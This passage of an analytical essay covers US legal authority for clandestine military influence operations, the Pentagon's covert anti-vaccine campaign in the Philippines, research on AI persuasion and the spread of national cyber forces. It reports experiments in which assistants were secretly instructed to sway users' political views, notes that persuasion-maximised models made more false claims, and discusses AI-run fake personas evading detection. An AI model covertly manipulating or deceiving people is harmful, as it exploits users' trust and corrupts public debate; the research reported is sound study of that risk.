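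Congress approved purposes including "preparation of the environment, influence, force protection, and deterrence of hostilities", and the military may pursue them where there is no fighting. The influence provision is in some respects broader than the cyber one. Its definition of a clandestine operation refers to protecting allies and American "interests", while the matching part of the cyber definition refers to attacks on the United States and on the Pentagon's own assets.

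Congress wrote that section 1631 should not be read to "limit, expand, or otherwise alter" the defense secretary's authority. But legal certainty can matter as much as new power, because a commander is more likely to approve an operation when there is little risk that lawyers will later decide it needed the president's signature.

The act also created a senior adviser on information operations and required quarterly briefings covering all clandestine operations in the information environment. It called for a common vocabulary, an independent office to measure results, and a study of whether the Army should have an Information Warfare Command. Nearly six years later, senators were still complaining that officials confused the basic terms.

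In December 2022 Congress added reporting rules for PSYOP, officially called military information support operations. According to the U.S. Code, the Pentagon must now tell the defense committees about a new plan within 48 hours, including its audience, methods, cost and expected outcome, and report on all such plans every year. The same law bars clandestine operations designed to influence opinion or politics in the United States.

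| | Covert action | Clandestine cyber operation | Clandestine influence operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who authorizes it** | The president, in a written finding | The president or the defense secretary | The president or the defense secretary |
| **Which committees hear** | Intelligence | Armed services and appropriations | Armed services and appropriations |
| **When they hear** | Normally before it starts | Within 48 hours if it is sensitive, otherwise quarterly | Within 48 hours for a new PSYOP plan, otherwise quarterly |

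### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

The best-documented use of this freedom began a few months after section 1631 became law. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) reported that the US military used fake accounts to undermine Filipinos' trust in Chinese medical aid, including the first COVID-19 vaccine available to them. The article drew on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, contractors and researchers.

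In March 2020 Chinese officials suggested, without evidence, that an American service member might have brought the coronavirus to Wuhan. China was also sending masks to poorer countries and promising them vaccines. General Jonathan Braga, who commanded American special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed Washington for permission to respond with propaganda. At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected that a health emergency was the wrong time to spread fear.

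The Pentagon had needed embassy approval for peacetime psychological operations in a country, so the diplomats' objections might once have stopped the Philippine campaign. But in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat, which allowed commanders to bypass the diplomats. Reuters also cites the law passed that year as explicit authority for clandestine influence outside war zones. Esper's order probably mattered more to the campaign, because it took away the diplomats' power to block it.

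Soldiers and contractors ran the campaign from a psychological operations center at MacDill Air Force Base in Tampa, Florida. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X, then called Twitter, that matched former officials' descriptions. Almost all were created in the summer of 2020 and centered on a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". One post paired a syringe with a Chinese flag and said both the disease and the vaccine came from China. Other posts called Chinese masks and protective equipment fake.

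US Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Central Asia, ran its own version for Muslim audiences. Its accounts spread claims that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and might be forbidden under Islamic law. Sinovac, the manufacturer, said its vaccine contained no pork products, and many religious authorities said that even a vaccine with gelatin would be permissible because it saved lives. In an internal investigation, X traced more than 150 fake accounts to Central Command and its contractors in Tampa.

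In the summer of 2020, Facebook executives told the Pentagon that they had easily identified the military's fake accounts and that the posts broke the company's rules. The military replied that many of the accounts were used for counterterrorism and promised to stop the COVID propaganda, but the campaign continued. Facebook then complained to the new Biden administration, and in the spring of 2021 the National Security Council ordered the military to stop all anti-vaccine messaging. Reuters found some anti-vaccine posts from as late as April and other deceptive COVID messages into the summer.

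The posts' effect on vaccination is impossible to isolate. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and President Rodrigo Duterte was threatening to jail people who refused. But a scare over a dengue vaccine several years earlier had already made many Filipinos wary, and they had their own reasons to distrust China. The accounts had tens of thousands of followers altogether, but Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. A senior officer involved said planners "weren't looking at this from a public health perspective", so they probably did not try to estimate the harm.

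A Pentagon review that began in late 2021 found other messages that a senior defense official described as "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military purpose. Auditors faulted the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from, and military leaders for losing control of contractors. The Pentagon restricted messaging aimed at whole populations and rescinded the parts of Esper's order that let commanders bypass ambassadors.

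In June 2024, after the Reuters investigation, the Pentagon told the Philippine government that it had "made some missteps" and that its oversight had improved since 2022. The Pentagon said the messaging ended in August 2021, according to Reuters' *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). A spokesman said an initial review had found the military "not responsible" for the specific Philippine posts that Reuters showed, but would not say whether contractors were. Senator Imee Marcos, who led a Philippine Senate hearing, called the campaign "evil, wicked, dangerous, unethical" and wondered whether the country had any legal recourse.

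In February 2024 General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to keep providing clandestine influence services to the military. The Pentagon evidently objected to the messages and the tradecraft, not to having the capability.

### How much attention the accounts got

In 2022, Twitter and Meta gave researchers a rare look at covert American accounts by sharing some of the data from two overlapping sets they had removed that summer. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) described a series of campaigns over almost five years that promoted American interests and criticized Russia, China and Iran. Twitter supplied nearly 300,000 tweets from 146 accounts, some of them openly American. Meta's data included 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages and 26 Instagram accounts.

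The researchers did not name a sponsor, but Meta (2022) later linked the part of the network on its platforms to people associated with the US military. The operators used computer-generated faces, posed as independent news outlets and probably bought followers. Some groups of accounts posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, a clear sign of automation.

The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19 percent of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers. Two videos from the Central Asian group reached hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook, but one was a television report about a farmer growing fruit in the desert. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data disclosed their connection to the US military.

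These figures are the best available evidence that such campaigns mostly fail to attract attention, but they don't measure the Philippine operation, since the Philippines isn't on Meta's list of target countries. Likes are also a poor guide to persuasion, because a worried parent can read a post about pork in a vaccine and act on it without clicking anything. Still, campaigns with so little visible response seem unlikely to have changed a region's politics. Better AI-written text might increase the response, but the accounts' main difficulty seems to have been finding any audience.

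### What formal doctrine would add

The United States already has most of the legal authority it would need for standing influence operations, as well as contractors and a facility in Tampa that can run them. Designating a cognitive domain would not change the covert action rules, because Congress already changed them in 2019 without such a designation.

Doctrine would make influence operations more routine and harder to reverse. The Pentagon could withdraw parts of Esper's order after an internal review because it came from a single secretary. If manuals required every regional command to plan continuous influence operations, staffs would form around the task and officers would build careers on it. Commanders would also have a standard argument against stopping, which is that pausing gives up ground to an adversary who never pauses. Cyber Command makes much the same argument for persistent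 engagement.

Supporters could reply that formal recognition would improve oversight, and the cyber record partly supports them. The Hoover Institution's *The Domestic Legal Framework* argues that Congress and the executive branch cooperated effectively for a decade to build a legal structure for military cyber operations, with lawmakers regularly involved. Influence work remains more scattered. In 2022 Congress ordered the Pentagon to inventory its components that conduct influence operations through cyberspace, which suggests lawmakers did not have a reliable list.

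A clear definition could also close a loophole. The 48-hour rule of 2022 applies to plans for military information support operations, but a similar campaign that planners call military deception might reach Congress only through a quarterly briefing. A single category with one reporting rule would make the label matter less.

The cyber rules are a useful model for influence operations. If the military had been obliged in 2020 to report any influence operation with a medium or high risk of collateral effects, political retaliation or unintended detection, the vaccine campaign should have met all three tests. Facebook detected it within months. But officers who were not thinking about public health might well have rated the collateral risk as low, so someone outside the operation, such as a health agency or the embassy, would need to make the estimate.

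In Reuters' account, a company's complaint to the White House led to the order to stop, and Congress played no part, even though the law already required quarterly briefings. Congress could write a stricter rule for influence operations now. It wrote the 2022 rules without waiting for the Pentagon to define cognitive warfare or recognize a cognitive domain.

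## What AI adds to military influence operations

AI has made propaganda cheaper to write, and in experiments its arguments have been more persuasive than those of trained people. It has done much less to help online campaigns get attention, which many fail to do, and it has not made their results easier to measure. Planners who want influence operations to run as continuously as Cyber Command's operations in foreign networks therefore face problems with attention and measurement that cyber planners mostly did not.

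Planners of an influence operation choose an audience and write messages for it. They run the accounts that publish the messages, sometimes talk with the people who respond, and then try to work out whether any of it succeeded.

### Choosing an audience

People who worry about AI propaganda often expect it to use personal data to find the argument that will work on each individual. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, as part of a study that also appeared in *Science*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants then rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

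In some conditions the model also had information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, or their age, gender and party. This information increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point, while a typical conversation moved people by about nine points.

By contrast, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues that found messages matched to a reader's psychological profile significantly more persuasive than generic ones. The results may differ because a chatbot can learn what people think by talking to them, so data gathered in advance adds less, while the writer of a single message has to guess. Either way, the chatbot finding weakens Robert Green's case for defining cognitive warfare around the personal data that lets an adversary tailor its messages.

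Personal data could still help an operation find the right people. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the petition, even though opinions changed mostly among those who had not. A planner who wanted a protest would therefore do better to look for sympathizers than to argue with opponents.

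### Writing the messages

Before AI, written propaganda needed a large staff. At its height in 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed about 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

In September 2023, DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian operation, switched from copying articles to rewriting them with AI. Its operators had been copying from other sites, mainly the right-wing Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replacing the original outlet's name with their own. After the switch, they used one of OpenAI's models to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. Researchers can date the change because some published articles still contained the model's instructions, including notes that an article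 favored Republicans or took a cynical tone about NATO.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023. After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period, on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the old ones. The operators also had the model score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite. Other things at the site may have changed at the same time, so AI may not account for all of the extra output.

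Before it used AI, DC Weekly was already producing hundreds of articles a week by copying them, at almost no cost. AI probably helped mainly by disguising the copies and letting the operators give mainstream articles whatever slant they wanted. Most of these articles seem to have been there to make the site look like a working newspaper, so that readers would trust the dozen or so invented stories the operators cared about. One of them, about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users and some members of Congress. After the BBC exposed the site, the operators quickly built similar ones under other names.

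### Talking to people

AI's greatest advantage is in conversation. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. Models were more persuasive when instructed to use plenty of facts and evidence than when instructed to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people's views changed.

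Larger models were generally more persuasive, but training and instructions mattered more than size. The researchers had a small, freely available model draft at least a dozen replies at each turn, then used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, matching a much larger commercial model from the previous year. A government with modest computing power could do the same without being bound by the limits that AI companies place on their own products.

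Beliefs about well-known candidates are harder to move. In Lin and colleagues' study of voters in Nature, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the chatbots raised support for their candidate by two to three points on a 100-point scale, more than the average political advertisement. People who had opposed the candidate moved more than supporters. In a similar test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. The researchers repeated the candidate experiment before national elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants in these trials knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the results are weak evidence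 about covert operations.

Trials with newer models have found larger advantages for AI. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with real campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. A short video in favor of cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, while a conversation with an AI raised it by 20.3. Instructions to rely on facts made some models more persuasive but one of OpenAI's noticeably less so, so the 2025 finding that such instructions increase persuasion may not hold for every system.

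*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test for AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers did no better than the debaters. None of the 275 people tested in the debating studies was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

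The AI outperformed the debaters mainly because it was faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, its lead over debaters who had practiced against it disappeared. The advantage may therefore be much smaller for an AI posing as a human stranger, since it would look suspicious if it always sent 300-word replies in less than a second.

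The same study contacted participants again months later. Earlier trials had followed people for only one or two months, and the longer follow-up shows how much of the effect fades.

| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Share of the original effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o on policy issues (2025)** | One month | 36 to 42 percent |
| **Chatbots on the 2024 US election** | One month | About a third |
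| **AI against human persuaders (2026)** | Five to ten months | 14 percent |
| **The human persuaders in that study** | Five to ten months | 5 percent, too small to distinguish from zero |

The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. This gives a military reason to run continuous operations, since most of the effect of a single burst of messages would be gone by the following year.

### Persuasion and accuracy

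The most persuasive systems in the 2025 experiments also made the most mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 81 percent of the AI's claims were accurate across all conversations. When they told one version of GPT-4o to fill its arguments with information, accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that a system built for maximum persuasion would move people by about 16 points, and by 26 among those who initially disagreed, but that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

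The false claims seem to be a side effect. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 20 or 30 facts in ten minutes probably runs out of good ones.

If so, the trade-off should weaken as models learn more, and it may be weakening already. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a newer model that made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 study, and 95.7 percent of them were above the accuracy threshold. The result covers only one model at one time, but it is good news for anyone who wants NATO to rely on truthful, openly attributed messages, because being honest might make them only slightly less persuasive.

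In the 2026 study with the debaters, people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and the inaccurate claims were about as persuasive. A commander willing to lie would face no obvious penalty during the conversation, though the operation might suffer later if someone exposed it.

### Why real campaigns do less

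These results come from paid study participants. The best study of a real campaign, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), found almost no effect. It surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 election and recorded what appeared in their feeds. Most were exposed to something from a foreign campaign between April and November, but 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to Russian accounts. In the last month of the election campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from the national news media and 35 from American politicians, and the median number of Russian posts was zero.

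The people who saw the most Russian posts were strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in their opinions, hostility toward the other party or vote. The study was observational and covered one platform, so it can't exclude a small effect in a close election. It also examined posts rather than conversations, and the AI experiments show that conversations are more persuasive.

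That difference matters only if people have the conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the assistant to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. Other users had an ordinary assistant, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

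Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which express an effect relative to how much people's answers normally vary. One open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On an imaginary ballot measure, the hidden persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. The researchers chose basic income because it could come up in conversations about jobs and money, and they added economic news to the app when too few users were reaching the topic. The assistant still mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was supposed to influence never saw a mention. Politics is also rare in ordinary use of AI assistants. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that in late September 2026,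 weeks before the midterms, about half of one percent of American conversations with its Claude assistant concerned elections or voting.

The rarity of the hidden remarks does not fully explain why they changed few minds. The assistant raised basic income more than twice as often with users whose habits gave it many more chances to do so, yet these users were no more persuaded. Remarks short enough to go unnoticed may also be too short to persuade many people. The hidden remarks had a median of 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

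Users still noticed to some extent, as those with the persuasive assistant were slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it. A military would have a harder task than the researchers, because it does not own the assistant. It would have to control one that people already trust, or persuade strangers to talk with an unfamiliar account for about ten minutes, as long as the laboratory conversations lasted.

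The study may understate how much AI could influence politics. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions and did not train it to persuade. A determined government or company could be less restrained, and people may come to discuss politics with AI more often. A shift of one percentage point could also decide a close election, though the experiment was too small to distinguish that result from no effect.

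### Running the accounts

If attention is the main obstacle, AI could help by running more accounts and making them more believable. Robotic posting times helped expose the American network that Twitter and Meta took down in 2022. An AI system could easily vary its posting times and remember what each persona had said.

Governments and contractors have been working on AI systems for influence operations. In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University released internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, that describe a system for profiling people online and generating tailored posts for fake accounts. US Special Operations Command has asked industry for AI agents to help it produce and adapt messages for foreign audiences at a larger scale. Sales documents and product requests like these are evidence of what militaries and their suppliers want, but they can't establish that the products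 work.

AI companies' reports on accounts they have shut down give a better idea of everyday practice. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described state-linked operators who mostly used chatbots for familiar jobs such as translating, drafting comments and inventing personas. Anthropic also found a commercial service that used Anthropic's model to decide when fake accounts should like, share or comment on posts. OpenAI reported that most of the operations it disrupted had reached few real people. The companies can report only on operators who use their products and get caught, so the reports probably leave out the most capable ones.

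Researchers writing in Science in 2026 warned of a further step, "AI swarms", in which large groups of AI-run personas would keep stable identities, coordinate with one another and adjust to how people react, with little human supervision. The main danger they describe is a false impression of consensus. Someone who would ignore a stranger's argument might still change their mind if most of their neighbors seemed to disagree with them. The chatbot experiments provide little evidence about this, because each participant talked with one AI at a time.

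In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon writes that the nightmare scenario of AI skewing elections through mass persuasion "isn't even close", and worries more about a gradual loss of trust in institutions. The 2016 data also support a narrower objection to swarms, which is that adding accounts may add little reach. In the feeds that Eady and colleagues examined, 1 percent of the Russian accounts produced 89 percent of the Russian posts that people received. By election day, 75 to 80 percent of the exposure came through retweets, usually by ordinary people the users had chosen to follow.

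More accounts would therefore not increase reach proportionately. The swarm researchers could reply that agents that learn from each post would find the few successful personas sooner, and this is the strongest reason to take their warning seriously. But platforms could learn too, and a large coordinated group leaves more traces than one good impostor does. Some operations also don't need to persuade anyone. A military can bury an accurate report under hundreds of contradictory ones without readers believing any of them, and AI suits that purpose very well.

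### How an influence operation differs from a cyber weapon

A cyber weapon usually exploits a flaw in software. Once the software's maker finds the flaw and publishes a patch, the weapon stops working on every machine whose owner installs it. There is no equivalent patch for people's susceptibility to persuasion. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that an AI label did not detectably change the effect of messages that moved readers by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, even though nearly everyone who saw the label believed it.

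Warnings about motive work better. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that telling people a chatbot leaned toward the opposing party made it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that a chatbot persuaded people less when it disclosed that it was trying to persuade them. These warnings are weaker than a software patch because defenders have to identify the operation first, and a rumor may have spread by then. But a belief planted by an operation tends to fade on its own, unlike an unpatched software flaw.

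Attackers also know much less about what they have achieved with an influence operation than with a cyberattack. When Cyber Command cut off the Internet Research Agency's internet access in 2018, its operators could check whether the connection was down, even though nobody could say what difference that made to voters. People running an influence operation can confirm that they published a post, count its views, and perhaps find out whether real people shared it, but they can't directly observe how it affected anyone's thinking.

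Rushing and colleagues reject reach and engagement as measures of success. They separate acute effects, such as a commander hesitating for an hour, from chronic ones, such as a population losing trust in its government over several years. An exercise might measure acute effects reasonably well, but chronic effects build up so slowly, and have so many possible causes, that a military could hardly ever prove it was responsible for them.

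Opinion surveys solve only part of this. In petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between a strategy's effect on people's opinions and its effect on whether they signed. Information-heavy arguments were among the best of eight strategies at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign. The people running an operation could therefore measure a real shift in attitudes without knowing whether anyone would act differently.

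Small effects are also hard to detect. The stealth experiment had 2,566 people in its final comparison and estimated the change on its imaginary ballot measure at between a loss of 1.6 points and a gain of 3.7. The researchers would have needed about seven times as many people to distinguish a one-point gain from no effect. They also had a randomly chosen control group and participants who had agreed to answer questions. A secret campaign in a hostile country usually has neither, and asking people about its messages could expose it.

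### Claims and budgets without good measurement

Officials tend to measure a program's output when nobody can measure its effect. A contractor can count posts, accounts, followers and views, and AI increases the first two at very little cost. DC Weekly's operators did better on those measures after September 2023 because they published far more articles. Wack and colleagues found that each article remained about as persuasive as before, but they didn't try to show that more people had changed their minds.

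Defenders are similarly tempted to present reach as influence. After 2016, Facebook estimated that 126 million users might have seen Russian content over two years, and Eady and colleagues calculated that at least 32 million American Twitter users might have. Both figures are accurate as estimates of possible exposure, but they are easily mistaken for estimates of influence. The median user in Eady and colleagues' survey saw nothing from Russian accounts in the last month of the campaign. Russian operators could use the large figures to impress their superiors, and American officials could use them to ask for money to fight the operators, so neither had much reason to mention the median.

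Claims that influence programs work are hard to disprove. If an adversary's story spreads, officials can say they need a larger program, and if it doesn't, they can say the program is working. A cyber command can make the same argument about attacks that never happened, and the dispute over persistent engagement shows that its overall results are uncertain too. But most of the Pentagon's cyber money goes to protecting its own systems, where an auditor can check whether encryption was installed. Influence programs have much less spending that can be checked this way. Cyber Command's growing AI budget is a poor guide to influence programs, since its published purposes don't include persuasion.

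Weak evidence that influence operations work removes the ordinary check on decisions to fund or neglect them. A commander who can't demonstrate results may lose money to one who can, which may help explain why NATO members have neglected strategic communications. But spending can also jump after an alarming election or a report on a rival's new AI system, even if the programs it pays for have never changed anyone's behavior. That spending can then be hard to cut. The Pentagon kept buying clandestine influence services after its own review had criticized the contractor's work on the vaccine campaign.

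A military could better measure the effects of its messages, at least those it publishes openly. It could withhold a campaign from a randomly chosen part of the audience, then survey both parts for differences in some action as well as in opinion. Someone other than the contractor would have to do the measuring, such as the independent office that Congress called for in 2019.

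## How states copied and answered one another

In 2000 seven countries had a military force for operations on computer networks, and by 2018 there were 61. The United States decided to treat cyberspace as a domain early in that period, but hardly any governments followed until several years later, after attacks on Estonia and Georgia. Some governments copied others or had help from allies, and some were responding to a rival. Responding to a rival is the more worrying pattern for minds, because each side's preparations can give the other a reason to prepare.

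### Who built cyber forces, and when

The figures come from *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces* (Blessing, 2020), a dissertation that tracked 172 countries from 2000 to 2018 and left out the 21 United Nations members without an active military. It defines a cyber force as an active-duty military organization with the authority to direct network operations for strategic ends, which excludes civilian spy agencies, reserve units and technical teams that only keep military networks running.

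| Year | Countries with a cyber force | Average number added per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 7 | – |
| 2007 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 2010 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 2015 | 48 | 4.6 |
| 2018 | 61 | 4.3 |

Between 2007 and 2018, 51 countries created cyber forces, or about 4.6 a year. The rate jumped after 2007 and then stayed roughly level. If each new force had prompted several others, the spread should have sped up, at least for a while. Particular neighbors could still have been racing each other even though the overall rate was steady.

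Newer counts use other definitions. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) reports that over 40 states had publicly established some kind of military cyber command and at least a dozen more planned to. Chatham House cites a 2022 study that found 37 states with cyber units or commands. These totals are lower than Blessing's, probably because they count only publicly acknowledged organizations. There is no sign that countries have been closing their cyber organizations. In October 2025, Ukraine's parliament approved a bill to create a Cyber Force, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Ukraine's Future Cyber and Space Forces*.

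Seven countries had cyber forces before the Joint Chiefs listed cyberspace as a domain in 2004: the United States, Russia, China, Israel, North Korea, Greece and Thailand. One more country had created a cyber force by 2005, and another two had by 2007. Foreign militaries had little to imitate at that stage, because the Pentagon explained little about the new domain in public until 2010. Argentina, Brazil and Peru created cyber forces in 2008, before Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command.

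Cyberattacks explain the timing better. In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, floods of junk traffic blocked the websites of its government, banks and newspapers. Georgia suffered similar attacks during its 2008 war with Russia. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious code that had wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. In WTOP's *America 250 Cyber Command and the new battlefield* (2026), former NSA official Larry Pfeiffer says the Estonian case showed that "an entire nation could be disrupted". Yet Estonia moved slowly. Its first cyber force in Blessing's data was a 2009 center inside a signals battalion, and it did not establish its Cyber Command until 2018.

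Craig's *Understanding the Proliferation of Cyber Capabilities* tested the link between cyber incidents and the creation of military network units in 95 countries. A country that had suffered a known incident in the previous three years had a 9.8 percent chance of creating a unit in a given year, compared with 3.1 percent for other countries. But 32 of the 51 new units appeared in countries with no recent incident on record. Some of those countries may have suffered undisclosed attacks. Others may have been alarmed by an attack on a neighbor, which this test would miss.

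Kostyuk (2024), in *Allies and diffusion of state military cybercapacity*, argues that alliances, as well as threats, help explain the spread of military cyber capacity. Countries with cyber skills help allies that lack them, because a weak ally's network endangers everyone connected to it. The weaker partners accept the help because it is easier than starting alone, and some invest in their own capacity for fear that their allies might otherwise abandon them in a conventional war.

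Blessing's figures, published in NATO CCDCOE's *13th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2021), fit this account. Only three NATO members had cyber forces in 2007. By 2018, 23 did, or about four in five, compared with roughly a quarter of countries outside the alliance. NATO members are also richer than most countries, and many are close to Russia, so the gap can't all be due to the alliance. NATO did not recognize cyberspace as a domain until 2016, when most of these forces must already have existed.

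Most countries that copied the idea of a cyber force did not copy the American design. Blessing sorts the 61 cyber forces of 2018 by who ran them and how high they ranked. Thirty-three belonged to intelligence, signals or other support branches, 17 were joint organizations drawing on several services, and 11 belonged to a single service. Only ten, counting the United States, were joint commands that reported directly to the top defense official. Israel left the work with Unit 8200, an electronic intelligence unit that dates from the 1950s, and Nigeria put its command inside the army. The Americans were still admired abroad, though, and in June 2026 National Defence Journal, a Vietnamese military publication, described them as among the world leaders.

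If cognitive warfare spreads in the same way, governments will probably at first give the task to existing intelligence, signals or PSYOP units more often than they create new cognitive commands. This would make the spread hard to count.

### When defense looks like attack

Some governments built cyber forces in response to a particular rival. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the second state arms too and the first ends up no safer than before. This can happen even if neither side wants a war. A government may build forts along its border only because it fears invasion, but the same forts could protect the supply lines of an advancing army.

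Buchanan, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, argues that the security dilemma is especially bad in computer networks. Kello (2017), reviewing the book in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, explains that sophisticated malicious code has to fit its target, so an attacker must enter the target's systems long before a war to learn how they work. Early in the Obama administration, American hackers entered Iran's Fordo nuclear site and the country's financial, transport and air defense systems, in case negotiations over the nuclear program failed.

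A cautious defender also has a reason to break into an adversary's network. From inside, the defender can watch the adversary's hackers, learn which targets they will try next and prepare countermeasures. "Defend forward", the American justification for operating in foreign networks, rests on similar reasoning.

A government that discovers an intruder in its networks can't easily tell whether the intruder came to spy or to attack. Even a spy learns things that would help an attacker, and Modern War Institute's *Ben Buchanan, The Cybersecurity Dilemma* adds that an intruder's intentions can change overnight. It is safest to assume the worst, so the government is likely to send its own hackers into the other side's networks.

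Governments have long been unsure of each other's intentions, but they could at least count tanks and ships by satellite, which they can't do with code. The only good way to learn what cyber weapons a rival has is to break into its networks, and doing so is itself alarming.

Kello criticizes Buchanan for focusing on states. In 1998 three teenagers broke into American military logistics systems, and Pentagon officials at first blamed Iraq. Private hackers were also prominent in the attacks on Estonia and Georgia. Such hackers make the problem worse than Buchanan's model implies, because a government may build up its forces against a rival that did nothing. But governments have lived with constant intrusions for decades and have treated most of them as spying, so the dilemma explains suspicion and spending better than it explains war.

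### Richardson's equations

The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described this kind of spiral with a pair of equations, published in 1960:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two sides' levels of armament, and dx/dt is the rate at which the first side's level changes. The constant k measures how strongly the first side reacts to the other's arms, a measures how much the cost of its own arms restrains it, and g represents grievances or ambitions that would lead it to arm even if its rival had no arms. The second equation describes the other side in the same way.

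If the two sides are identical and start from the same level, x always equals y, and the first equation becomes dx/dt = (k − a)x + g. If g is 1, a is 0.3 and k is 0.2, both sides settle at 10, where 0.1x equals 1. If k rises to 0.4, the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.1x + 1, which can't fall to zero, so both sides arm without limit. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real pair of countries.

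| Time | Armament of each side when k = 0.2 | Armament of each side when k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

An observer would learn little from the first few readings about which case it was. At time 10, both sides are arming quickly in both columns, and one column levels off only later. Any new military technology probably looks like the start of an arms race at first.

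The model reaches a stable level whenever a times b is greater than k times l, even if one side is less restrained than the other. If one side reacts strongly (k = 0.4), the other reacts weakly (l = 0.2), and everything else stays the same, they settle at 70 and 50. One government that reacts weakly can therefore stop a runaway race, although both sides end up far above 10.

Declaring a domain could affect any of the three constants. If it creates a military organization that wants to grow for its own reasons, g rises. Doubling g in the first example doubles the final level to 20 but doesn't start a race. If the label makes a rival's units look more threatening, k rises. If it weakens the officials who normally resist the spending, a falls. Either of these changes could turn a stable rivalry into an unlimited one. The real constants would also change over time, and governments react to what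 they believe a rival has, which they may judge badly in cyberspace.

### Attempts to measure a cyber arms race

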